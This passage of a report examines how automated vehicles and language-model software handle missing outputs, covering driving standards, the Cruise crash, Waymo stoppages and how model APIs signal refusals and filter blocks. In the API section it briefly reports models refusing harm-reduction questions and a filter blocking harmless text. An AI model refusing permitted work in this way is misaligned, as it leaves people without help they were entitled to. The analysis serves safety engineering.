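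An in-lane stop avoids this if the car can still detect its lane. A shoulder stop gets the car out of traffic, but the system must also know that the shoulder is empty and that nothing is approaching from behind. A car that has lost part of its perception may therefore be unable to reach the best place to stop.

The standard covers the manoeuvre from start to finish, but not how the system detects a failure or decides to start the manoeuvre. ISO explains that many cases can start a manoeuvre and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. The final draft contains clauses on monitoring the system's status and on triggering conditions, but both are probably short, since the contents list of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) puts them on the same page as four other clauses.

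This exclusion matters for a missing output because a stop can begin only after something detects that the output is missing. A car could make a perfect in-lane stop on the test track and still drive on when its detector loses track of a pedestrian. ISO also leaves safety requirements for faults to ISO 26262 and those for hazards without a fault to ISO 21448.

### UN Regulation 157: ten seconds for the driver

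UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed. The original 2020 version limited the function to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event or a failure, the demand has to come as soon as the system detects the problem.

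The system has to intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. The car slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and switches on its hazard lights. If the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once.

These numbers give the distance the car needs before a planned event. If v is the speed in metres per second and the car keeps that speed until the manoeuvre begins, the distance is

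d = 10v + v²/(2 × 4).

At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 + 35 = 202 metres before it stops. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 + 163 = 524 metres and takes about 19 seconds to stop.

The system has to keep driving during those ten seconds, although it may slow down. This suits a planned event, because the system still works, but is less suitable when the demand follows a perception problem, because the car then relies on impaired perception for up to 361 metres. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the system to detect conditions that reduce its detection range and compensate for them, for instance by slowing down.

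Ten seconds is also far too long to wait when the software misses a single object. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the software had about half a second. Regulation 157 has a separate emergency manoeuvre for imminent collisions, and the system doesn't wait for the driver before starting it. But the system must first recognise the danger, so the manoeuvre can't help if the software never detected the object or has already filtered it out.

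Two other provisions come closer to addressing silent omissions. The regulation requires the system to check its own performance continuously, for example by confirming that it has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared detection range since the car started. Such a check can reveal a blocked or misaligned sensor, but not that a working detector has missed a particular motorcycle.

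Under the other provision, a single perception malfunction without a failure should not cause a hazardous event. The manufacturer has to explain how its design achieves this and satisfy the technical service, which tests vehicles for the approval authority. So the rule covers a detector that misses something even though no part is broken. It doesn't specify how many consecutive misses count as a single malfunction, or what to do if two sensors miss the same object.

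### The 2026 UN rules

Regulation 157 covers one function, but on 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules for automated driving systems in general, from motorways to city streets. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the main requirement is that a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

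The rules divide automated driving features into ADSF-1, which may rely on a fallback user (a person who takes over when asked), and ADSF-2, which do not, although people may still be in the car. SAE objected when draft guidance suggested that the standard for stopping could be lower for ADSF-2. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that SAE proposed text under which both kinds would aim to stop in a safe, lawful place after leaving the conditions they are designed for (their operational design domain). It also reports that the drafting group had not fully explored how their fallbacks should differ, and that experts recommended leaving out one explanation until the next phase of work.

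The UN rules call the end state of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition" instead of a minimal risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters made a matching change to one table in May 2026, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more modest, since a stop in a live lane may reduce the risk without being the safest stop possible.

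The rules specify when a car has to reach this condition, but not how it must get there or where it must end up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance in which the car is fully stopped with its parking brake, and possibly its hazard lights, on. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space.

Manufacturers must report when a system needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. But according to an SAE paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the rules require no such report if the car stops in an unsafe place (a term they don't define), or if it reaches the condition but conflicts with other road users occur. A regulator who counts only failures to reach the condition would therefore miss both cases.

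### What the UN rules require of perception

The draft global version required a system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, as quoted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. Under this wording, a system that misses a pedestrian in the car's path is in breach even if nothing is broken. Sidley also notes that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. For example, it didn't specify what share of pedestrians a detector may miss or at what distance it must detect them.

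The manufacturer has to present a safety case arguing that the risk is not unreasonable, have an audited safety management system, and monitor its cars in use. According to a summary of the Forum's March session in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a car industry group, objected to this vagueness in its comments on the draft, arguing that nobody can yet measure the performance of "a competent and careful human driver". It also considered the rule against causing collisions too absolute, partly because something can block a sensor's view. That objection is reasonable when a person steps out from behind a van, but not when the software detected something and then deleted the detection. The Alliance still supported adopting the draft.

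Monitoring cars in use may not fill the gap. The Alliance describes reporting thresholds based on injuries that need medical attention and vehicles that need towing. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who jumps out of the way, the event may reach neither threshold, and the car may have no record of the pedestrian.

Delegates were already discussing changes a few months after the vote. GlobalAutoRegs lists several papers for an October 2026 meeting that concern missing outputs from a component or a person:

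- Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the car must fall back to a mitigated risk condition if the time for a handover runs out and the user is not suitably engaged. They also wanted this to happen directly, without a handover, if there is too little time for one.
- The UK suggested possible requirements for cases where a car expects remote support and doesn't get it. The San Francisco power cut was a case of this kind, since some replies came late.
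- Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one model performs the whole driving task. Investigators have trouble tracing the cause of an error in such a system, and there may be no list of objects in which to look for a missing pedestrian.
- Another UK paper found requirements for which the text has no specific assessment. An authority could then have a rule without an agreed way to check it.

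GlobalAutoRegs also lists a request to authorise the drafting group to write amendments to the new rules.

### Legal status

There are two UN texts because there are two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, in which authorities approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

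The number 185 is still formally provisional. In its official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) calls the text "Draft United Nations Regulation No. [185]", but working papers since then have omitted the brackets.

The same notice shows that the Forum's vote in June did not bring the regulation into force. Under the treaty, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice. It would then enter into force on the date of adoption, about the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an estimate of roughly one month for entry into force.

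The global technical regulation has no direct effect on drivers or manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a national process to incorporate some or all of it. A party that decides it can't must give written notice and state the reason. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations, although the text may influence them.

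In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, requires a risk manoeuvre at Level 3 if the fallback user doesn't take over. GlobalAutoRegs lists the standard as applying to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

### Missed detections without a fault

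The standards that deal most directly with missed detections cover design and evidence, and don't prescribe how a vehicle should stop. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when a system causes a hazard without malfunctioning, because its specification or performance is insufficient. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had an insufficient specification because it didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A detector that can't recognise dark clothing at night has insufficient performance.

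Engineers following ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual posture, that could make an insufficiency in the system hazardous. They can then improve the system, restrict where it operates or hand control to the driver. They must also look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and must justify them, so there is no general limit on missed pedestrians.

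Silent omissions make such criteria hard to check. Suppose a manufacturer accepts at most one hazardous miss per 10 million kilometres, and misses occur independently at a constant rate. To support that claim with 95% confidence, its test cars have to drive about 30 million kilometres without a miss. If the testers notice only a third of the misses, the required distance rises to about 90 million kilometres. If they don't know what share they notice, they can't calculate the distance.

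ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Manufacturers have to derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the whole vehicle, manage the training and test data, and analyse how errors in the component's output could cause harm. They can also use measures outside the model, such as a monitor or a second sensor, to reduce the effect of those errors. An analyst could treat a missed pedestrian as an output error and trace its effect on braking, but the document sets no maximum miss rate or confidence threshold.

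UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, covers what a safety case has to contain. It lists many topics and common mistakes, and the manufacturer has to address the relevant ones or justify leaving them out. The lists include missed and false detections, degraded sensors, and how the vehicle behaves when only part of it works. For example, if a car continues at lower speed after losing a camera, the manufacturer has to argue in the safety case that this mode is acceptably safe. An assessor can object that the argument depends on the car always detecting the camera failure.

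The table compares the documents. Only Regulation 157 gives the driver a fixed number of seconds.

| Document | What triggers the fallback | Who acts | Time allowed | End state | Are silent omissions addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016, Level 3 | System failure or leaving the ODD | The user | At least several seconds of continued driving | Manual driving or a minimal risk condition | No |
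| SAE J3016, Levels 4–5 | System failure or, at Level 4, leaving the ODD | The system | No figure | Minimal risk condition | No |
| ISO 23793-1 | Outside its scope | The system | Covers only the manoeuvre | A stop, in lane for type 2 | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Planned or unplanned event, or a failure | The driver, then the system | Normally 10 seconds before the manoeuvre; none for a severe failure | Standstill, usually in lane | Partly, through self-checks and the rule on single perception malfunctions |
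| 2026 UN rules | For example a fault, a collision, leaving the ODD or a failed handover | The user or the system for ADSF-1, the system for ADSF-2 | No fixed figure | Mitigated risk condition | Indirectly, through the duty to detect relevant objects and the safety case |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The manufacturer decides | The manufacturer decides | Derived from the hazard | The manufacturer decides | Yes, as hazards to analyse, but with no maximum rate |
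| UL 4600 | The safety case has to justify it | The safety case has to justify it | The safety case has to justify it | The safety case has to justify it | Yes, as a topic for the safety case |

An aircraft cannot pull over, so its fallback has to be another way to keep flying, such as a pilot or a conventional system. Certification rules for large aeroplanes already require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and that the crew receive information about unsafe system conditions. In a 2024 concept paper on learned components, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define an ODD for the model itself and to monitor whether its inputs stay within it. This guidance is not yet binding, but it is more specific than the road rules about what to monitor. An input monitor can warn that a runway image is too dark for the model, but the model can still miss the runway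 in an image that passes this check.

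## Does stopping make an automated vehicle safe?

Under most rules, an automated vehicle's last fallback is to stop, and there are strong physical reasons for this. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing from 50 to 25 km/h removes three quarters of it. Stopping removes the rest, and a stationary car can't run anyone over. Stopping also gives the sensors time to collect more images and a remote operator time to look at the scene before the car does anything else.

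But stopping removes only the car's own kinetic energy. When everyone on a motorway drives at 100 km/h, the car behind isn't closing the gap, but once the automated car has stopped in its lane, an inattentive driver can hit it at 100 km/h. The stopped car may also block a tram or an ambulance. Moving to a better place before stopping avoids some of these problems, but the car has to drive there with whatever perception it has left.

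### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from their reports. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light, since Cruise commissioned them and the published technical analysis leaves out many details.

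The taxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
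|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the taxi is accelerating at about 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane; the taxi has reached about 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software drops its track of her, then classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead; the taxi is travelling at 30 km/h |
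| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | It sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the taxi begins to slow down |
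| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Cruise says in its summary of the findings that the taxi "unavoidably" struck her. But according to Koopman, Exponent found that the taxi could have avoided touching her by braking the moment she entered its lane. The distances make this plausible. At 30 km/h, braking at 7 m/s² takes about 4.8 of the 6.6 metres, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond. The software sent its braking command half a second later than that, and the taxi had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her.

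### How missing detections led to the pullover

The software classified the collision using the objects it had tracked just before impact. By then it was tracking the woman only intermittently, and the taxi's body hid much of her from the lidar. It wrongly classified the collision as her hitting the side of the car. According to Cruise, this is why the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The tracker's omission led to a wrong value in the collision diagnosis, much as stale data does in Pumfrey's example of a function that calculates correctly.

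A map error contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't recognise this and tried to move further over.

Throughout the manoeuvre, the taxi had information that could have led it to stop. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs during the whole event. After the collision, the software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman argues that the taxi's recent data should have been enough to keep it stopped, because the software had been tracking a pedestrian who was probably hit by another car a few feet away and then disappeared. He thinks the taxi should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move.

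Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman therefore stresses functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448.

Two mechanisms helped, and neither had to recognise a person. The taxi braked because the software detected "occupied space" directly ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user. Pan and colleagues take a similar approach, with a system that can brake based on an object's position alone. The braking came too late to soften the impact much, but it stopped the taxi. The wheel-slip check then ended the pullover. The woman's body was resisting the taxi's movement, which made the left front wheel spin, and the software slowed the taxi because it no longer had accurate control. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

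### Is the minimal risk condition the least risky state?

Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition, as defined in SAE J3016, only has to reduce the risk of a crash, not make it as low as possible, and that safety is outside J3016's stated scope. He considers the term relative at best. The Cruise taxi was stationary 1.78 seconds after the impact, and staying there would have been far safer for the woman than moving to the software's target position.

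Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it. He also concludes that the car should wait briefly for remote assistance, even if it blocks traffic. Cruise's remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, or about three seconds after the taxi first stopped. They could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi was already pulling over.

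The case for waiting is strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that blocking the lane while an operator looks does 1 unit of harm and that moving with a person under the car does 1,000. Moving at once is better only if the probability that someone is there is below 0.1%. There is little basis for assuming a probability that low when the car has just hit an object that its software has classified as a presumed vulnerable road user.

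Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to move so soon partly because of public criticism. Its taxis had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency crews, and a company that hears complaints mainly about blocked lanes has a reason to make its cars clear them quickly.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Operators may be slow to reply, as they were in the December 2025 power cut, and a rule that made cars wait after every scraped bumper would block many lanes. Waiting would also be wrong for a car that a collision has left on a railway crossing. This is compatible with Koopman's argument against treating any one manoeuvre as the safe one regardless of the scene.

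### Robotaxi stops in 2026

A Waymo taxi was involved in an incident at a San Diego trolley crossing on 16 November 2026. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that the taxi backed through the crossing gates at a station, and that the city's transit agency was investigating. Waymo didn't answer the broadcaster's questions. According to a station guard's account, which the Bosnian news site Mondo relays from local television, two passengers got out when the gates began to come down. The empty car then reversed through the lowered gate, breaking it and the car's rear window. Nobody was hurt.

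The cause of the stop is unknown. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier* says the car had apparently taken a wrong turn, but neither the agency nor Waymo has confirmed this, and the article dates the incident a day later than KPBS does. Staying put would have been dangerous, so breaking the gate was probably the right thing to do.

The transit agency had already warned that Waymo's cars could shut down and block trolley tracks, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The Commission's staff approved the company's expansion on 14 August. They ruled the agency's objection outside the scope of their review and noted that safe operation on public roads is a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

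Two days after the San Diego incident, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked traffic at Oak and Cole streets and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo suspended its service at around 11 a.m. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the mayor counted at least five immobile cars. One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before operators remotely moved her car to the right-hand lane.

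Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. This leaves open whether they stopped because they detected the water, which would be a decision, or because water got into their electronics, which would be a breakdown. Waymo had not yet responded to Engadget's request for comment when the article was published.

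In another case, a driver stuck behind two stationary Waymo cars at a traffic light filmed herself and posted the video on 20 May 2026. According to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, she sat through ten green lights before calling the police, and the cars still hadn't moved after 50 minutes. No cause has emerged. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) also gives no public explanation for a larger event in China that April, when at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic.

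On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo car in Texas alarmed onlookers by stopping between the arm of a railway crossing and the tracks as a train approached. Waymo's explanation, summarised in BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026), was that the warning lights had only just started to flash, and the software calculated that braking hard enough to stop before the arm could get the car hit from behind. The car therefore stopped beyond the arm, more than 2.5 metres from the tracks. If that account is right, no output was missing, because the software compared two risks and chose where to stop.

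This evidence is not enough to attribute any of the unexplained stops to abstention. To a bystander, a car whose detector has abstained on an input looks the same as one that has lost its wireless connection or is waiting for an operator, and telling them apart would require the company's logs.

### Robotaxis that should have stopped

Automated cars have also kept driving where stopping would have been safer. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 and was swept into a creek. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, but in May its cars drove into flooded streets again in Atlanta. In one ride that included both kinds of failure, a car took a newspaper reporter through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded.

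After the Texas floods, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions, which might be why its cars stopped at the water in San Francisco, though nobody has confirmed this. The trade-off resembles the earlier one between missed pedestrians and false alarms. If entering deep water does 100 units of harm and blocking a street unnecessarily does 2, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 2/102, or about 2%. Most stops near that threshold would be in front of harmless puddles. If the street is an ambulance route and blocking it does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20/120, or about 17%.

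A company can avoid much of this trade-off by keeping its cars off the road. Waymo paused its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because more storms were forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A car kept at the depot doesn't block anyone, although some passengers lose their ride. This works only for hazards that can be forecast, and most missed detections can't be.

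Closed motorway lanes were a more persistent problem. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, which led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a secondary source, reports from the recall filing that the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other motorway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is an omission in perception, whereas giving too much weight to other hazards is a planning error that could occur even if perception had found every cone. The filing's wording doesn't make clear how often each happened.

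Waymo changed its software and put its cars back on freeways in July. In November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101, and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. From 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and said the new incidents followed corrective action for the earlier ones. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway driving in other states too.

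Another recall on 20 November covered closed lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that such cases are hard because they depend on reading other people's intentions, and the written rules of the road give little help with that. An officer's raised hand can require a car to stop at a green light. A car that misses the gesture has no other reason to slow down, so it doesn't start a fallback.

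### What the crash statistics leave out

These incidents are a small part of Waymo's driving. The company says it provides more than half a million trips a week. In its application to California regulators, Waymo uses its own analysis to compare its driverless cars' crash rates with human benchmarks on surface streets, and concludes that its system is already making roads safer. An independent look at federal data, in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling and that its cars caused few significant injuries.

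A good crash record is evidence about the whole system, including its stops. If fallback stops often led to rear-end collisions, the crash rate should reflect that. But a comparison on surface streets can't show how safe the cars are on motorways, where a stationary car is in the most danger and where the construction-zone incidents happened.

Crash statistics also leave out harm that occurs without a collision, such as a patient getting worse because a stalled taxi held up their ambulance. BGR reported that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on 1 March 2026, but did not say whether the delay harmed anyone.

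Even some collisions could go unrecorded. The federal reporting order, as California's utilities commission described it in 2024, covers crashes in which the automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before impact. If a system switches itself off after a stop and another driver hits the car a minute later, the order could fail to cover the crash.

### How often do fallback stops cause harm?

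No public dataset shows whether stopping makes an automated vehicle safe. The closest data come from California, where the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies to report "stoppage events", which are stops from which the car can't proceed without outside help. Companies report fleet totals for stops of at least 30 seconds and details of each stop that lasts two minutes or more. The details include whether the car blocked a travel lane, a crosswalk or a fire station, whether it was within 7.5 feet of a railway, and how the stop ended.

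The Commission's staff first proposed requiring a report for every minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox objected that many of these don't indicate a problem, and asked to report only cars that someone had to retrieve. The final definition is a compromise, but it makes the data less useful for judging fallbacks because it leaves out cars that stop in a live lane and drive on without help, while including cars that stopped for a routine reason and then got stuck. Reports don't have to give the cause, and they include injuries only if the company also filed a federal crash report.

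Few figures are public. Hatlestad (2026), a member of a climate campaign group, says in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo redacts where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long. Waymo's filings confirm that it claims confidentiality for its regular stoppage data, but it made an exception for the power cut of December 2025. It withheld the number of stops at a hearing in January, but three weeks later, in a filing to the Commission, Waymo (2026) disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. That is an average of almost two stops for each of the 829 cars that were in the area at some point during those 11 hours.

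More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, fewer than 64, someone had to retrieve the car. Under the narrower rule the companies had wanted, they would have had to report only those stops.

Waymo cautions that the total includes cars waiting in ordinary congestion, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Although a high share of the cars drove on, their stops may still have been necessary, because an operator may have supplied the missing answer.

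The filing gives no count of injuries. Even if there were none in the 1,593 stops, and the stops were independent, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/1,593, or one in 530 stops, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be roughly one injury a week if one in every 1,000 of Waymo's half a million weekly trips included such a stop. The real uncertainty is larger because stops on the same streets on the same evening are not independent, and stopping on a motorway is very different from stopping at a dark traffic light.

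California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces broader reporting by companies, though the reports may not include the data that is needed. The new rules also let officials close an area to automated vehicles during an emergency, and any car already inside has to leave. A car that is waiting for help can't comply, so violations could serve as a rough record of stops that got in the way of emergency crews.

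To judge whether stopping was safer, an analyst would also need to estimate what would have happened if the car had kept driving. That requires knowing each stop's cause and location, the surrounding traffic and what the sensors had detected. Companies could replay recordings of these events in simulation with and without the stop, as researchers already do to find unnecessary interventions by runtime monitors. No robotaxi company has published such a comparison for its fallback stops.

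## What does software receive when a language model does not answer?

A program that calls a language model sends a request over the web and receives a message with the model's text in one field and various labels in others. A non-answer, which is any result the program can't use as an answer, can arrive in the same form as a good answer, so the program may get no sign that something has gone wrong.

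Each message also has a status code. Many non-answers come with a code of 200, which means that the server handled the request. Codes in the 400s and 500s mean an error, and software libraries usually interrupt the program when they receive one, so developers tend to notice those failures.

### How each non-answer arrives

The table covers eight kinds of non-answer and the signals for them in three providers' interfaces. It draws mainly on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and *Stop reasons and fallback*, OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, and Google's *Safety and content filters*. Words in quotation marks are values or field names that a program can check.

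| Non-answer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Ordinary text | Text in a separate "refusal" field | Ordinary text |
| "I don't know" | Ordinary text, "end_turn" | Ordinary text, "stop" | Ordinary text, "STOP" |
| Clarifying question | Ordinary text, "end_turn" | Ordinary text, "stop" | Ordinary text, "STOP" |
| Empty reply | "end_turn" with no content | Missing text | Missing text |
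| Cut off at the length limit | "max_tokens" or "model_context_window_exceeded" | "length", or status "incomplete" | "MAX_TOKENS" |
| Broken format | Text that the program can't parse | The same | The same |
| Block by a separate filter | "refusal", usually with a policy category | "content_filter", or an error such as "cyber_policy" | "blockReason" for a request; "SAFETY" or a similar value for a reply |
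| Timeout | No reply before the program's own deadline | The same | The same |

An "I don't know", a clarifying question and many refusals have the same label as a correct answer, so a program can recognise them only from the text. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 responded to a question about filters for injecting drugs with a polite apology, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 gave advice.

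Providers also differ on whether they report a block as an error. Anthropic's "refusal" value comes from safety classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and replies. It arrives with status 200. Blocked Gemini requests also return 200, according to a reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum. But OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code for suspicious requests, and this error can arrive after part of the answer. A program that handles blocks correctly with one provider may therefore miss them with another.

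The reason software receives for a failed or cut-off reply can be wrong or missing. *Object generation failed with OpenAI*, a help page for the AI SDK programming library, explains that a "content-filter" label can appear because the developer specified an unsupported data format. In the forum thread *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user found that the field meant to explain a cut-off reply was empty for GPT-5 but worked for the smaller GPT-5-mini. OpenAI may have fixed this since.

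Google's guide lists "off" as the default for its adjustable filters on recent models, but a later passage gives a medium threshold as the default, so it is safer for developers to set the threshold themselves. A strict setting can block harmless text. In the guide's example, a program tells a model to be mean and requests rude things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter classifies the response as harassment and deletes it.

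### Sending a refused request elsewhere

Anthropic can pass a refused request to another of its models if the developer turns this option on. The developer can name up to three models or let Anthropic choose. The reply includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where one model took over from another. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model. Those replies have no marker because no model refused, so the program has to check the model's name to tell which one answered.

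The option doesn't cover every case. Anthropic recommends no second model for some kinds of refusal, and if the second model is overloaded, the program receives the original refusal. The option also doesn't work for batches, in which a developer submits many requests for later processing. A refused item in a batch comes back marked "succeeded". The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a guide to its testing software, says the software ignores the fallback setting on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, although it gives a warning. A company that moves to one of these platforms could therefore lose its fallback.

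OpenAI at first rerouted some requests without asking users. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how classifiers sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2, which had weaker cybersecurity skills. Request logs showed which model had answered, but only a test version of one program displayed a notice at the time. For GPT-5.6, according to an OpenAI help page, users can choose to retry with a faster, less capable model, and this control won't switch models silently.

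When a request is rerouted, the software still receives an answer, but a weaker model may miss things the first model would have found. Unless the program records which model answered, nobody can check whether sensitive requests get worse results.

A person can also serve as the fallback. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* tested a filter that replaced answers it judged incorrect with advice to contact a healthcare provider. The filter cut the error rate from 31.9% to 10.8% for the weakest model, Mistral Large, but only from 6.5% to 5.2% for the most accurate, o3. These rates did not count replacing a correct answer as an error. The researchers thought the filter would probably be counterproductive with real patients, who would have to call about questions their instructions already answered. It also left too many harmful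 errors to work as a safety measure.

### How a refusal becomes "nothing found"

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to extract drug reactions from 10,000 clinical notes, 300 of them about overdoses. The safety classifier refuses 10% of the overdose notes and none of the others. For each refused note, the following happens:

1. The program receives a message with status 200, the label "refusal" and no content.
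2. It ignores the label, reads the text field and gets an empty string.
3. The parser finds no reactions in the empty string and returns an empty list.
4. The database stores the list.
5. A report counts the patient among those with no drug reactions.

The model refused 30 of 10,000 notes, or 0.3%, but those 30 are among the most serious, and they are now recorded as "none". The model declared each abstention, and the program turned it into a silent omission at step 2. From step 4 on, nobody can distinguish these records from those of notes in which the model found no reactions. An empty list of pedestrians is ambiguous in the same way.

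Ordinary programming habits can turn a missing answer into an empty string. Anthropic's sample code checks for refusals but returns an empty string for any other reply that contains no text. When Google's filter blocks a reply, the text field contains Python's "None", which a programmer may convert to an empty string to prevent a crash.

A strict format can cause a similar problem. OpenAI lets developers supply a schema, a description of the fields that each reply must contain. The model tries to fill in these fields even if the input has nothing to do with them, and may invent values. To avoid this, OpenAI suggests telling the model to return "empty parameters" or a specific sentence when the input is unsuitable. In the hospital's program, an empty list could mean either "this note has no drug reactions" or "this text is not a clinical note", but a specific sentence would distinguish the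 two.

A cut-off reply may still contain part of the answer. If a note describes three reactions and the reply ends after the second, a strict parser rejects the text, but a parser that adds the missing brackets stores two reactions without indicating that a third is missing. Anthropic therefore advises developers to discard any partial text that arrives before a refusal.

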